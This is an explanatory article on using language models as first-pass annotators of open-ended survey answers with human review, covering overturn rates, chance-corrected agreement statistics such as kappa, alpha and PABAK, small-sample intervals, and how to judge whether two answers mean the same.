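# Language models as first-pass annotators of free-text human answers, and how often human reviewers overturn them

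## How annotation by a model with human review works

Annotation means labelling pieces of text so that researchers can count and compare them. Survey researchers usually call it coding, and they need it for open questions, which people answer in their own words. For a long time research assistants, students or paid crowdworkers did this by hand. Many researchers now give the first pass to a large language model (LLM), a program trained on huge amounts of text that can follow written instructions, and have people check its output. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, says its staff use AI tools for tasks that include sorting open-ended survey answers into categories. The first-pass annotator is the person or model that labels every item before anyone checks the labels.

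### Six answers to one question

Suppose a survey asks, "What would you save from a burning house?", and six people reply (the answers are invented):

- my dog
- The dog!!
- Biscuit, our old labrador
- my dog's ashes
- photo albums
- my phone, all my pictures are on it

The researcher wants to know how many people would save a pet. A program that compares the answers character by character finds six different answers. Ignoring capitals, punctuation and small words such as "my" and "the" makes only the first two match. Searching for the word "dog" misses Biscuit and wrongly counts the ashes.

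People who grade short factual answers have the same problem. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) gives the example of a question whose recorded answer is "Federal Bureau of Investigation", where "the FBI" and "F.B.I." are equally good replies. Matching rules reject some such correct replies and accept some wrong ones. Counting shared words is less strict but still crude. In an example from *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025), "The early Polish state" scores zero against "Poland", although the two mean the same thing there.

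The researcher wants to know whether two texts are semantically equivalent, which means that they say the same thing for the purpose of the study, whatever their wording. "My dog" and "my cat" are equivalent in a study of whether people put animals before property, but not in a study of dog owners. *Common to Whom?* (Madhusudan, More and colleagues, 2026) compared everyday customs across five regions of India. Asked which fabrics are auspicious for celebrations, people in one region answered "silk" and people in another "silk and cotton". The team counted these answers as different because it required exactly the same practice. If it had accepted partial overlap, it would have counted the two regions as agreeing.

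People don't always group answers the same way either. For *ProtoQA* (2020), a collection of common-sense questions with 100 free-text answers each, two experts separately sorted each list of answers into groups and then agreed on a final version. Their separate groupings were close but not identical, averaging 83.17 on BLANC, a measure of how similar two groupings are.

### From codebook to final label

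Annotation starts with a codebook, a written list of the categories and rules that annotators apply. For the burning house question, it might have five categories (pet, photographs, keepsake, electronics, other), each with a definition and some examples. Pangakis, Wolken and Fasching (2023), in *Automated Annotation with Generative AI Requires Validation*, advise giving the human coders and the model the same codebook, because different instructions may describe slightly different concepts.

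The codebook then becomes the core of the prompt, the text the researcher sends to the model along with the answer. For example, Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* used an open question about politics to find out whether respondents were answering in good faith. The published prompt describes six categories, including "relevant", "gibberish" and "non-sequitur", with realistic sample answers for each. Under its rules, a misspelled word does not count as gibberish, and an answer that fits two categories goes only in the more likely one.

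The model returns a label for each answer. A human reviewer reads the answer and keeps or changes the label, and whatever stands at the end is the final label, the one that enters the analysis. The six answers might fare like this:

| Answer | Model's label | Reviewer | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| my dog | pet | keeps | pet |
| The dog!! | pet | keeps | pet |
| Biscuit, our old labrador | pet | changes | other |
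| my dog's ashes | pet | changes | keepsake |
| photo albums | photographs | keeps | photographs |
| my phone, all my pictures are on it | electronics | changes | photographs |

Final labels differ from reference labels, which researchers treat as correct when they measure accuracy. Reference labels usually come from people who worked without the model. At Pew, two people independently coded 300 answers and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Staff then coded 900 more and treated the codes for all 1,200 as correct. They ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on the same answers, read the cases where it differed from the human codes, and revised the prompt. They repeated this several times, until the model matched the human codes on 89% of answers. GPT-4o then coded the remaining answers, nearly 10,000 in all. The 89% is probably slightly too high because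 Pew revised the prompt using the same answers it used for scoring. Pangakis and colleagues set aside some labelled texts for the final test.

What counts as "correct" also depends on the codebook. After people had finished coding the benchmark, Pew added a category for answers that an AI system had probably written. Those answers therefore kept "relevant" as their reference label, and Pew scored the model against that label.

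### What the reviewer sees, and which answers

In blind review, a human labels the item without seeing the model's label, and someone compares the two labels afterwards. In visible-label review, which survey researchers call dependent verification, the human sees the model's label before deciding. Madhusudan and colleagues used visible-label review. They collected 15,275 answers from 25 people, five in each region, and used GPT-4o to judge whether at least four of the five people in a region had given equivalent answers to a question. Two authors then reviewed every case with a tool that displayed the model's label next to all five answers.

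Reviewers are usually shown the model's label to save time, though this raises the concern of anchoring, in which a first suggestion influences a later judgement. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (Langner, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025), two annotators checked a model's emotion labels for 40 fragments of Polish text. Agreement, both between the annotators and with the model, ran between 70% and 80%. When the team hid the model's labels, agreement dropped slightly and the work took about 50% longer, so the team showed the labels again for the next 160 fragments. That was a sensible way to save time, but mild anchoring would also produce a slight drop, and 40 fragments are too few to tell whether it did.

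In a third arrangement, people check only some of the items, with the model's label either hidden or visible. Pangakis and colleagues had GPT-4 label each text at least seven times, with some randomness in its output. They suggest having a person review the texts whose label varied. About 85% of the texts got the same label every time, and the model was 19.4 percentage points more accurate on those than on the rest. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) describes a similar scheme in daily use for moderating videos. If the model is highly confident, the platform accepts its label. Otherwise a human annotator also judges the video, and if the two disagree, a second human decides. This arrangement saves human work, but nobody checks the labels that the model gets wrong with high confidence.

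In *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) used two models to tag 257 research papers by topic and a third to settle the 40 papers on which the first two differed. They then checked all 257 by hand, including the 217 on which the first two models had agreed.

### When a reviewer changes a label

An overturned label is a model label that the human reviewer has replaced with another. Under blind review, a disagreement between the model's label and the human's becomes an overturn if the human's label is chosen as the final one.

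An overturn doesn't always mean the model made a mistake. Of the three overturns in the burning house example, only one clearly corrects a model error. A dog's ashes are not a pet, so the reviewer was right to move that answer. The reviewer was wrong about Biscuit, perhaps from reading only the first word. In the third answer, the respondent names a phone but wants the pictures, so a careful coder could file it under either heading unless the codebook has a rule for such cases.

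In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, a model and human graders both marked answers written by GPT-4o, and agreed on 88.3% of them. Nearly all the rest, 10.8% of the total, were answers that the model marked wrong and the humans marked right. Some of these were true but underspecified. The model and the humans differed on whether such answers count as correct, which is a decision about the marking scheme. Pangakis and colleagues conclude more generally that poor agreement may mean that the humans erred, the model erred, or both. Reference labels can be unreliable too. Dhar and colleagues, reviewing four decades of work on evaluation, found recurring complaints about labelling errors, annotators of uneven skill, and ambiguous texts.

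### Why researchers work this way

In 2023, Pangakis and colleagues labelled slightly over 200,000 texts with GPT-4 for about $420, or roughly a fifth of a cent per text. The crowdworkers in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), who had to decide whether "they" meant one person or several, cost $40.98 per 100 examples. That rose to $93.33 per 100 usable examples because the researchers also had to pay people whose work they then dropped. The tasks differ, so the ratio between the model and crowdworker costs is only a rough guide. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* also warns against treating a provider's per-request fee as the full cost of using a model, since running one on a university's own cluster would have cost the researchers more.

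Having a model annotate first and people review its work also saves a lot of time. In *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026), this process took 24 hours, against an estimated 69 for doing everything by hand. Human review took about 21 of those 24 hours, so any large further saving would have to come from shortening the review.

Models are also more consistent than people. Langner and colleagues ran the same model three times and found an average agreement of 0.925 between runs, compared with 0.791 between their two human annotators. But a model can be consistently wrong, for example by filing ashes under "pet" on every run. Dhar and colleagues note that their two models chose identical tags for 84.4% of papers, and that this doesn't measure how accurate the tags were. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* advises against replacing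 the human voters with more models, because a second model often repeats the first one's label, which makes the vote uninformative.

Human reviewers check the labels because models can make serious errors. When the polling firm Langer Research tried an AI tool on open answers from a 2024 poll about education in Texas, the tool misclassified answers and missed their tone. Pangakis and colleagues used GPT-4 to repeat 27 labelling tasks from published social science and found a median accuracy of 85%, with wide variation between tasks. On nine of the tasks, GPT-4 either missed more than half of the texts that belonged in the category, or most of the texts it put there did not belong. Models have improved a great deal since then, but Pangakis and colleagues argue that even a strong model's labels need checking, because a researcher can still give it ambiguous instructions.

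### Good labels and unchanged labels

The quality of the model's labels is easy to confuse with how often reviewers change them. Measuring quality requires reference labels, but a record of the review is enough to calculate the rate of changes.

The reviewer changed three of the six labels, but that count doesn't show whether the review made the labels more accurate. If the codebook files a phone full of pictures under electronics, the model had five labels right and the review reduced that to four. If the codebook files it under photographs, the model had four right and the review raised that to five. A reviewer who approved everything would have changed no labels, however bad they were. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that using reviewed labels as the reference makes the model look more accurate than it is.

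Madhusudan and colleagues report that their two human reviewers agreed perfectly with each other, with a kappa of 1.0 (kappa is another chance-corrected score). According to a footnote, the reviewers overrode GPT-4o in 7.6% of cases on whether people within a region agreed, 28.9% on whether two regions agreed, and 24.5% on whether all five regions agreed. None of these figures is GPT-4o's error rate. The reviewers could see its verdict when making their own, and the two may have applied different rules to pairs of regions. Madhusudan and colleagues describe GPT-4o as looking for "similar concepts", while the reviewers required exactly the same practice. Some of the 28.9% may therefore be cases like silk and cotton, which are similar but not the same.

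It also matters whether people or models wrote the answers being labelled. In one project, Madhusudan and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare answers that people had typed, and later used Gemini 3.0 Flash to mark answers from eight language models. Human annotators checked 200 of the Gemini marks and agreed with 87–88%. Most published validation covers the labelling of model-written answers, often under the name "LLM-as-a-judge". *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), for instance, tested a judge of semantic equivalence on 100 lists of model responses. The judge's score matched the human score exactly for 66% of the lists and came within one point for 91%.

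Such figures may not carry over to a survey. Models tend to write fluently and at length. When Madhusudan and colleagues looked at 100 partly correct answers from one model, they found that 89 had simply added too much. But the people in Pew's examples wrote "Be fair" and "put GOD back", with no context to help a human or machine coder work out what they meant.

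## What agreement statistics can and cannot show

When a model labels answers first and a reviewer checks them, the easiest figure to report is the overturn rate, the share of checked labels that the reviewer changes. This rate depends on the reviewer as well as the model, so projects with very different error rates can report the same overturn rate.

### One overturn rate, many error rates

Suppose that every answer has one correct label, and that a reviewer who changes a wrong label always picks the correct replacement. Three numbers then describe the review:

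- *e*, the model's error rate, is the share of its labels that are wrong.
- *u*, undercorrection, is the share of those wrong labels that the reviewer leaves standing.
- *c*, overcorrection, is the share of the model's correct labels that the reviewer changes.

The overturn rate, O, adds the wrong labels that the reviewer fixes to the correct labels that the reviewer spoils:

O = e(1 − u) + (1 − e)c

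The error that remains after the review, R, adds the wrong labels that the reviewer misses to the correct labels that the reviewer spoils:

R = eu + (1 − e)c

Here are three invented projects with 1,000 labels each:

| | Good model, fair reviewer | Weak model, trusting reviewer | Excellent model, overactive reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model error (e) | 5% | 20% | 2% |
| Undercorrection (u) | 40% | 82% | 50% |
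| Overcorrection (c) | 1% | 0.5% | 3% |
| Wrong labels fixed | 30 | 36 | 10 |
| Correct labels spoiled | about 10 | 4 | about 29 |
| Overturn rate (O) | about 4% | 4% | about 4% |
| Remaining error (R) | about 3% | about 17% | about 4% |

All three projects would report an overturn rate of 4%. With the weak model and the trusting reviewer, one final label in six is wrong. With the excellent model and the overactive reviewer, review doubles the number of errors. Review adds errors whenever the reviewer spoils more labels than they fix, which is a real danger with a very accurate model because nearly all its labels are already correct.

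Solving the first equation for the model's error gives:

e = (O − c) / (1 − u − c)

If the reviewer never changes a correct label, an overturn rate of 4% means the model's error rate is 4% when the reviewer catches every mistake, 8% when they catch half, and 20% when they catch a fifth. Researchers can estimate the share of mistakes the reviewer catches by planting known errors among the labels, or estimate the model's error rate from a random sample that people label without seeing the model's answers.

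These equations simplify real reviews. With more than two categories, a reviewer can replace one wrong label with another, which makes the remaining error larger. Some answers, such as the phone full of pictures, may also have no single correct label.

If researchers score the model against the reviewed labels, its score is 1 − O, or about 96% in all three projects, although the models' true accuracy is 95%, 80% and 98%. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, measured how much this can inflate a program's score. Five trained students worked on 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. For each sentence, one student labelled every word's part of speech (noun, verb and so on) from scratch and another checked the result. Two more students corrected program output, one from the Turbo tagger and the other from the Stanford tagger.

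The students overturned 2.4% of the Turbo tagger's labels when they corrected its output, but 4.7% of its labels differed from the ones people made without it. For the Stanford tagger, the figures were 2.2% and 4.4%. The human-made labels also had mistakes. When one differed from the corrected Turbo label, a fifth student, who didn't know where either label came from, preferred the human-made one 64% of the time. The Turbo tagger's true error rate may therefore be somewhat below 4.7%.

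### Correcting for chance

Other statistics compare the labels of two or more annotators. The simplest is percent agreement, the share of items that two annotators label the same way. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, quote a 1955 definition that applies only to people "coding the same data independently".

Percent agreement is hard to compare across studies because some agreement happens by chance, and the amount varies. Two people who choose at random between two labels will agree half the time, and with three labels they will agree a third of the time. Chance agreement is also higher when one label is very common. In an example that Artstein and Poesio discuss, 95% of items belong in one category. Two people who assign labels at random in that proportion will agree on 90.5% of items, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than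 chance.

Cohen's kappa rescales percent agreement so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed proportion of agreement, and pₑ is the proportion expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which Meg and Owen each label ten items 0 or 1 and agree on six. Meg uses the label 1 twice and Owen uses it four times. By chance they would both choose 1 with probability 0.2 × 0.4 and both choose 0 with probability 0.8 × 0.6, so pₑ = 0.56. Kappa is then 0.04 / 0.44, or about 0.09, because their 60% agreement is only slightly above the 56% expected by chance.

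Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement. Dₑ is the disagreement that would result if someone pooled all the annotators' labels and dealt them out again at random. For two annotators, two labels and no gaps in the data, the formula becomes:

α = 1 − (n − 1)d / (n₀n₁)

In this version, *n* is the number of labels given (two per item), *d* is the number of items on which the annotators disagree, and n₀ and n₁ are the total number of times the two annotators used each label. For Meg and Owen, alpha is 1 − (19 × 4) / (14 × 6), or 0.095, which is almost the same as kappa.

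Alpha also works for larger groups of observers and incomplete data. Krippendorff calculates it for four observers and twelve items, with seven of the 48 labels missing, and gets 0.743. If the labels are ranks, such as grades, alpha can count a small difference as less disagreement than a large one, which raises the result for the same data to 0.815. Alpha leaves out items that only one observer labelled, because they have no second label to compare, so it can't be calculated for a project in which only one person labels each item.

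Prevalence-adjusted kappa, or PABAK (the letters stand for "prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa"), ignores how often the annotators used each label and assumes that chance would spread the labels evenly. With two labels, chance agreement is then always 0.5, and the formula is:

PABAK = 2pₒ − 1

Meg and Owen score 0.20. For *k* categories, the formula is (kpₒ − 1) / (k − 1).

Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so it is lower than percent agreement whenever agreement is less than perfect, even if the labels are evenly spread. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies in which models and medical experts judged the same material, and found agreement between 66% and 96%, with a median of 83%. It highlights one case with 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.59, and attributes the gap to the dominance of one category. But these figures imply a chance agreement of 51%, about what two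 evenly used labels would give. If there were two labels, the ordinary correction for chance explains the whole gap.

Percent agreement and kappa can also differ because researchers calculated them on different items. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared the verdicts of 21 language models with human preferences between pairs of answers. On one set of comparisons, MT-Bench, every model's percent agreement was at least 33 points above its kappa. Gemini 3.1 Pro had 84.9% agreement and a kappa of 0.51. Chance agreement would have to be about 69% to produce that gap, which is too high for labels that Norman and colleagues describe as balanced. Their percent agreement leaves out the pairs that people had called a tie, which probably explains much of the difference.

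### When one label is rare

Suppose two surveys ask what people would save from a burning house, and two annotators sort 1,000 answers from each into "pet" and "not pet". Few respondents mention a pet in the first survey, and about half do in the second. The annotators disagree on 50 answers in each survey.

| | Few pets | Half pets |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose "not pet" | 930 | 475 |
| Both choose "pet" | 20 | 475 |
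| Only annotator A chooses "pet" | 25 | 25 |
| Only annotator B chooses "pet" | 25 | 25 |
| Percent agreement | 95% | 95% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| PABAK | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Agreement on "not pet" | 97% | 95% |
| Agreement on "pet" | 44% | 95% |

In the survey with few pets, each annotator uses "not pet" 955 times and "pet" 45 times. Chance agreement is 0.955² + 0.045², or 0.914. The annotators' agreement exceeds chance by 0.036 out of a possible 0.086, so kappa is 0.42. In the survey where half the answers are pets, chance agreement is 0.5 and the annotators exceed it by 0.45 out of a possible 0.5, so kappa is 0.90.

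Researchers disagree about what to do with such a low kappa, and some treat it as a quirk of the formula. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves kappa out because most items in its test sets deliberately have the same label. It reports percent agreement, PABAK and another coefficient, Gwet's AC1, instead. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) keeps kappa and alpha but adds percent agreement because its models answer some questions with "no" almost every time.

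AC1 departs further from kappa than PABAK does. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* explains that AC1's chance term can never exceed 0.5. With two labels, this term shrinks as one label becomes more common, while kappa's grows. In the survey with few pets, AC1 is 0.95, compared with 0.90 when the labels are balanced. A reader used to kappa could easily misjudge such a number, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against interpreting AC1 on the scales used for kappa.

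Other researchers think the adjusted measures hide a real problem. PABAK is rescaled percent agreement, so it adds no information. *Navigating the Spectrum*, a comparison of AI and radiologists' findings in chest X-rays, objects that PABAK discards differences in how common each disease is, and that an even split of labels would mean half of all patients had each disease. *Virtual audits of the urban streetscape* recommends reporting PABAK alongside kappa because the two measure different things. Artstein and Poesio point out that adding unused categories raises this kind of score. With 70% agreement, PABAK is 0.40 for two categories and rises to 0.67 if eight empty categories are added.

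The last row of the table supports the critics, because agreement on "pet" is 44%. This is twice the number of answers that both annotators called "pet", divided by the total number of times they used that label (40 / 90). The disagreement doesn't affect a researcher who only wants the percentage of people who would save a pet, since both annotators count 45. But it is a serious problem for a researcher who wants to compare those people with everyone else, because more than half of the pet group would change with the annotator.

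A rare label doesn't always lead to a low kappa. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two examiners who decided from dogs' eyes whether the dogs were fit for breeding. For left eyes, the examiners agreed on 53 of 60 but both rejected only one, and kappa was 0.18. For right eyes, they both approved 51, both rejected six and disagreed on one, and kappa was 0.91. Rejections were rare in both groups, but kappa was high for the right eyes because the examiners rejected nearly the same ones.

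Kowalska and colleagues then rearranged the left-eye figures so that joint approvals and joint rejections were about equal, keeping the seven disagreements. Kappa rose to 0.77, the same as the PABAK of the original data. They conclude that adjusted indices help readers interpret kappa but can't replace it. For the left eyes, agreement on rejections was only 22%, which readers couldn't tell from the 88% overall agreement or the PABAK.

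PABAK can conceal even more than that. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) had a model label the steps in AI agents' reasoning, and three experts marked a sample of those labels as correct or incorrect. The experts' verdicts matched 92.6% of the time. Kappa was 0.067 but PABAK was 0.853, and Ríos-García and colleagues called the agreement substantial based on PABAK.

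Two experts reviewed the same 415 labels, with 98.8% agreement, a PABAK of 0.976 and a kappa of −0.006. These figures mean that they disagreed about five labels and never marked the same label as wrong. They agreed because both approved nearly everything. The high PABAK is therefore no evidence that they could recognise the same errors, although five cases are too few to show that they couldn't.

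When two annotators choose between two labels, researchers can avoid much of the argument by publishing the four counts at the top of the table, because readers can calculate every other figure from them.

### What each review design supports

All these formulas can be applied to any two columns of labels, but the meaning of the result depends on what each annotator saw and which items they checked.

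| Design | Researchers may report | Researchers may not report |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer sees the model's label | Overturn rate, with its interval | Inter-annotator agreement; model accuracy |
| Several reviewers see the same model label | Each reviewer's overturn rate; agreement among reviewers who saw the label | Agreement among independent annotators; model accuracy |
| People check only the items that the model put in one category | Precision for that category | Recall; overall accuracy |
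| People check only the labels that a program flags as doubtful | Overturn rate among flagged labels | Overturn rate or error rate for all labels |
| Two people label a random sample blind | Percent agreement, kappa, alpha and PABAK; agreement with the model; after settling differences, accuracy, precision and recall | Proof that the codebook measures the right thing |
| The model labels the same items several times | Self-consistency | Agreement with people; accuracy |

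Inter-annotator agreement is agreement between people who label independently, so it can't be measured with a single reviewer who sees the model's label. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) handle this case well in *HOLogicBench*. They used GPT-6 Astra to classify the errors in other models' answers to logic problems, and one person reviewed 64 of its classifications. The reviewer fully agreed with the model in 46 cases, agreed with its main verdict in 54, and agreed on whether the answer contained any definite error in 57.

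Wu and colleagues state that these figures measure neither the accuracy of the classifications nor agreement between independent people, because the reviewer could see what GPT-6 Astra had written. They also chose three wrong answers for every right one, so the figures don't describe the models' answers in general. A report must define an overturn, because the rate in this study is 28% if any correction counts, 16% for the main verdict and 11% for the yes-or-no question of whether there was an error.

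*Universal Dependencies for Learner English* (2016) uses the term "inter-annotator agreement", which Wu and colleagues avoid. In its collection of grammatically labelled sentences, students checked one another's work, and the term refers to the share of labels that the checker left unchanged. For parts of speech in the original sentences, that share was 98.35%. When students from the same project labelled newspaper sentences independently for Berzak and colleagues, they agreed on 94.78%. The texts differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but people who see an existing label are likely to leave it unchanged in some doubtful cases.

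Adding reviewers doesn't help if they all see the same model label. Suppose two people working blind would agree on 82% of items with two evenly used labels, a kappa of 0.64. If both instead see the model's labels and accept them with little thought on the same half of the items, their agreement rises to 91% and kappa to 0.82. Kappa corrects for chance agreement between independent people, but not for a suggestion they both saw. The perfect kappa between the two reviewers of the Indian customs answers has this weakness, since both saw GPT-4o's label.

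Berzak and colleagues cite a 1993 experiment in which annotators agreed on 92.8% of part-of-speech labels when they worked from scratch and 96.5% when they corrected a program's output. Some of that rise may be a real improvement, because a good suggestion prevents careless slips. The team that ran the experiment concluded that corrected labels were better, but Berzak and colleagues found in their own study that corrected labels were worse. Agreement can rise in either case, so it can't show which conclusion is right.

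When reviewers only approve or reject a model's labels, their rate of agreement with the model isn't comparable to their rate of agreement with each other. Ríos-García and colleagues report that the experts agreed with the model 95.7% of the time and with each other 92.6% of the time, and take this as a sign that the model matched expert quality. The first figure is just the share of labels that the experts approved. For one type of label, one expert approved 92.8% and another 99.3%. Two people with those approval rates can agree with each other on at most about 93.5% of items, however good their judgement is, so the expert who approved 99.3% was bound to agree with the model more often than with the other expert.

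The next design in the table leaves most items unchecked. Suppose a model labels 100 of 1,000 answers as "pet", and a reviewer reads only those 100 and confirms 90. Precision, the share of the model's "pet" labels that are right, is 90%. Recall, the share of all true "pet" answers that the model found, also depends on the 900 answers that nobody read. It is 90% if 10 of them should have been labeled "pet", but only 50% if 90 should have been.

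A researcher who calculates recall from the checked answers alone will always get 100%, because those answers can't include any where the model missed a pet. Medical researchers call this partial-verification bias, which occurs when only patients who test positive get the more reliable examination. In *LLM_annotate*, Rosenbusch (2026) had a model list what the characters in *The Simpsons Movie* do and what this reveals about their personalities. In a human check, 95 of 100 entries were rated correct. Rosenbusch doesn't treat this as recall, and notes that the check leaves out actions the model missed. The 95% measures precision, and the person judging the entries could see the model's answers, so undercorrection may have raised it.

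Checking only doubtful labels causes a similar problem. If a program flags 150 of 1,000 labels and the reviewer changes 30, the overturn rate among flagged labels is 20%. That is probably higher than the model's overall error rate, because the program picked out the hard cases. Dividing the 30 changes by all 1,000 labels gives an error rate of 3%, but this assumes that the other 850 labels are correct.

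If two people label a random sample blind, researchers can calculate all the statistics in this section. The two people's agreement shows whether different people can apply the codebook consistently, and researchers can compare the model with each person on equal terms. Once the two people have settled their differences, researchers can use the agreed labels to measure the model's accuracy, precision and recall. But Artstein and Poesio warn that two people can share a prejudice and agree on a mistake. If both coders misread a rule about ashes in the same way, for example, their kappa won't fall.

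### Small samples

Many reviews cover only 50 or 100 labels, so the overturn rate needs an interval. The usual textbook formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly when overturns are rare. With no overturns at all, it gives a margin of zero, as if the researcher had proved that the true rate was exactly 0%. The Wilson interval doesn't have this fault:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

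Here *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of labels reviewed and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

| Overturned | Reviewed | Overturn rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0% | 0% to 3.7% |
| 4 | 100 | 4% | 1.6% to 9.8% |
| 8 | 200 | 4% | 2.0% to 7.7% |
| 40 | 1,000 | 4% | 3.0% to 5.4% |
| 7 | 64 | 11% | 5% to 21% |

The last row is the yes-or-no question from *HOLogicBench*. Rosenbusch also gives intervals of 89% to 98% for the 95 correct entries and 0% to 5% for the single entry rated incorrect. In one validation set in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, annotators agreed on 49 of 50 items, or 98%, which is compatible with true agreement anywhere from about 90% to nearly 100%.

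If the reviewer changes none of *n* labels, the upper 95% limit on the overturn rate is about 3/*n*, or 3% for 100 labels. If the true rate were 3%, the chance of no overturns in 100 labels would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5%. The 3% limit is slightly lower than the 3.7% in the table because it puts the whole 5% risk on one side.

These calculations assume that the labels are a random sample and independent. Kowalska and colleagues note that two eyes of the same dog are not independent, and that ignoring this makes intervals too narrow. The same problem arises when one respondent writes several answers, or when many labels come from one document. The experts' 2,492 paired verdicts in the study by Ríos-García and colleagues came from 25 records of agents at work. A rough correction divides the number of labels by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of labels per respondent and ρ is the correlation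 between overturns for the same respondent. With five labels each and a correlation of 0.25, 100 labels carry about as much information as 50 independent ones.

Kappa can be even less certain than an overturn rate, because it may depend on a few rare cases. For the 60 left eyes, the 95% interval around the kappa of 0.18 ran from −0.02 to 0.38.

A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the overturn rate, but it doesn't solve the problem illustrated by the three invented projects. Even if reviewers overturned exactly 4% of a million labels, the remaining error rate could be 3% or 17%.

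### A model's agreement with itself

When researchers run one model several times on the same items, they can calculate kappa or alpha between the runs. The result measures the model's consistency but not its accuracy, since a model can give the same wrong label in every run.

Low agreement between two runs puts a minimum on the model's error rate. When the runs give an answer different labels, at most one of them can be correct, so if they differ on 10% of answers, the model's average error across the two runs must be at least 5%. High agreement doesn't show that the labels are accurate, because runs that agree on every answer can have any error rate.

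Norman and colleagues found this pattern in models that judged pairs of answers. They presented each pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose the first position about as often as the second. Qwen 3 8B departed from an even split by 19 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 12.5, yet both scored at least 0.95 for consistency between repeated runs. A model that always chose the first answer would get a perfect consistency score. Gemini 2.5 Pro departed from an even split by only 0.2 points, so the problem varies widely even between models in the same family.

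In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, score each of 300 texts three times on a scale from 0 to 100. Nine people scored the same texts without seeing the models' scores. LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the texts, and Qwen did so for 92.3%, but their correlations with the average human score were only 0.275 and 0.340. Disagreement among the people can't explain these low correlations, since the average correlation between two of them was 0.967.

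LLaMA was more consistent than the other model, but its scores were further from the human scores, exceeding them by 23 points on average. The two models' scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.531) than either model's did with human scores. Much stronger models are now available, and their scores may be far closer to human ones, but researchers can only find out by comparing them with labels from people who worked independently.

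## Judging whether two answers mean the same

Whether two answers count as the same often depends on how much detail a study needs. Suppose a survey asks, "What could you not live without?", and three people reply "car", "vehicle" and "my Toyota". A transport planner who wants to know how many people depend on motor vehicles can count all three as one answer. An insurer that charges different rates for cars and motorcycles can group "car" with "my Toyota", but not with "vehicle", which might be a motorcycle. A manufacturer studying brand loyalty has to keep "my Toyota" separate from the other two.

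A model has to guess which level of detail the researcher needs unless someone specifies it.

### Turning equivalence into a test

The simplest method is to show a model two texts and ask whether they mean the same, yes or no. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, used this method to collect different wordings of the same test question. They asked GPT-5 and GPT-5.4-mini whether each new wording had the same intent, assumptions and answer as the original, and whether the two were interchangeable. For example, "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city is France's capital?" pass this test, while a wording that adds or drops a condition fails it.

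Entailment gives a stricter definition. One statement entails another if the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second. If Ana's Toyota is a car, "Ana drives her Toyota" entails "Ana drives a car", which entails "Ana drives a vehicle", but neither entailment holds in reverse. Two texts are equivalent only if each entails the other, so "car", "vehicle" and "my Toyota" all count as different. Faghih and colleagues added this as a second filter, accepting a new wording only if a small program trained to recognise entailment scored it above 0.75 in both directions.

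Two-way entailment became widely known through semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues (2024) used to detect when a language model is making up an answer. The researcher asks the model the same question several times and groups the answers that entail each other. In its simplest form, the entropy is:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*. The entropy is 0 if ten answers all fall into one group and 1 if they split evenly between two. The result depends on how finely the researcher groups the answers. When a model answers "a car" five times and "a Toyota" five times, the entropy is 1 if the researcher separates those answers and 0 if the researcher merges them, although the two answers don't contradict each other.

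Long answers can agree on some points and differ on others. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens*, split each answer into separate claims and label each claim according to whether the other answer supports it, contradicts it or does neither. The similarity score is the share of claims from both answers that the other answer supports. If one answer makes four claims, the other makes six, and each supports three of the other's, the score is 6/10. In this basic version, contradicting a claim lowers the score no more than omitting it.

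Researchers who mark factual answers usually compare them with a reference answer, and for years they did this by counting shared words. In *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022) showed that this method can give badly wrong scores. "Napoleon" scores zero against "Napoleon's", while "rain" scores 0.67 against "infrequent rain", which means nearly the opposite.

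Bulian and colleagues proposed a one-way definition instead. A new answer is good enough if it keeps all the relevant information in the reference and adds nothing misleading or excessive. If the kind of vehicle matters to the question, the rule gives these results:

| Reference answer | "car" | "vehicle" | "my Toyota" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "car" | accept | reject | accept |
| "vehicle" | accept | accept | accept |
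| "my Toyota" | reject | reject | accept |

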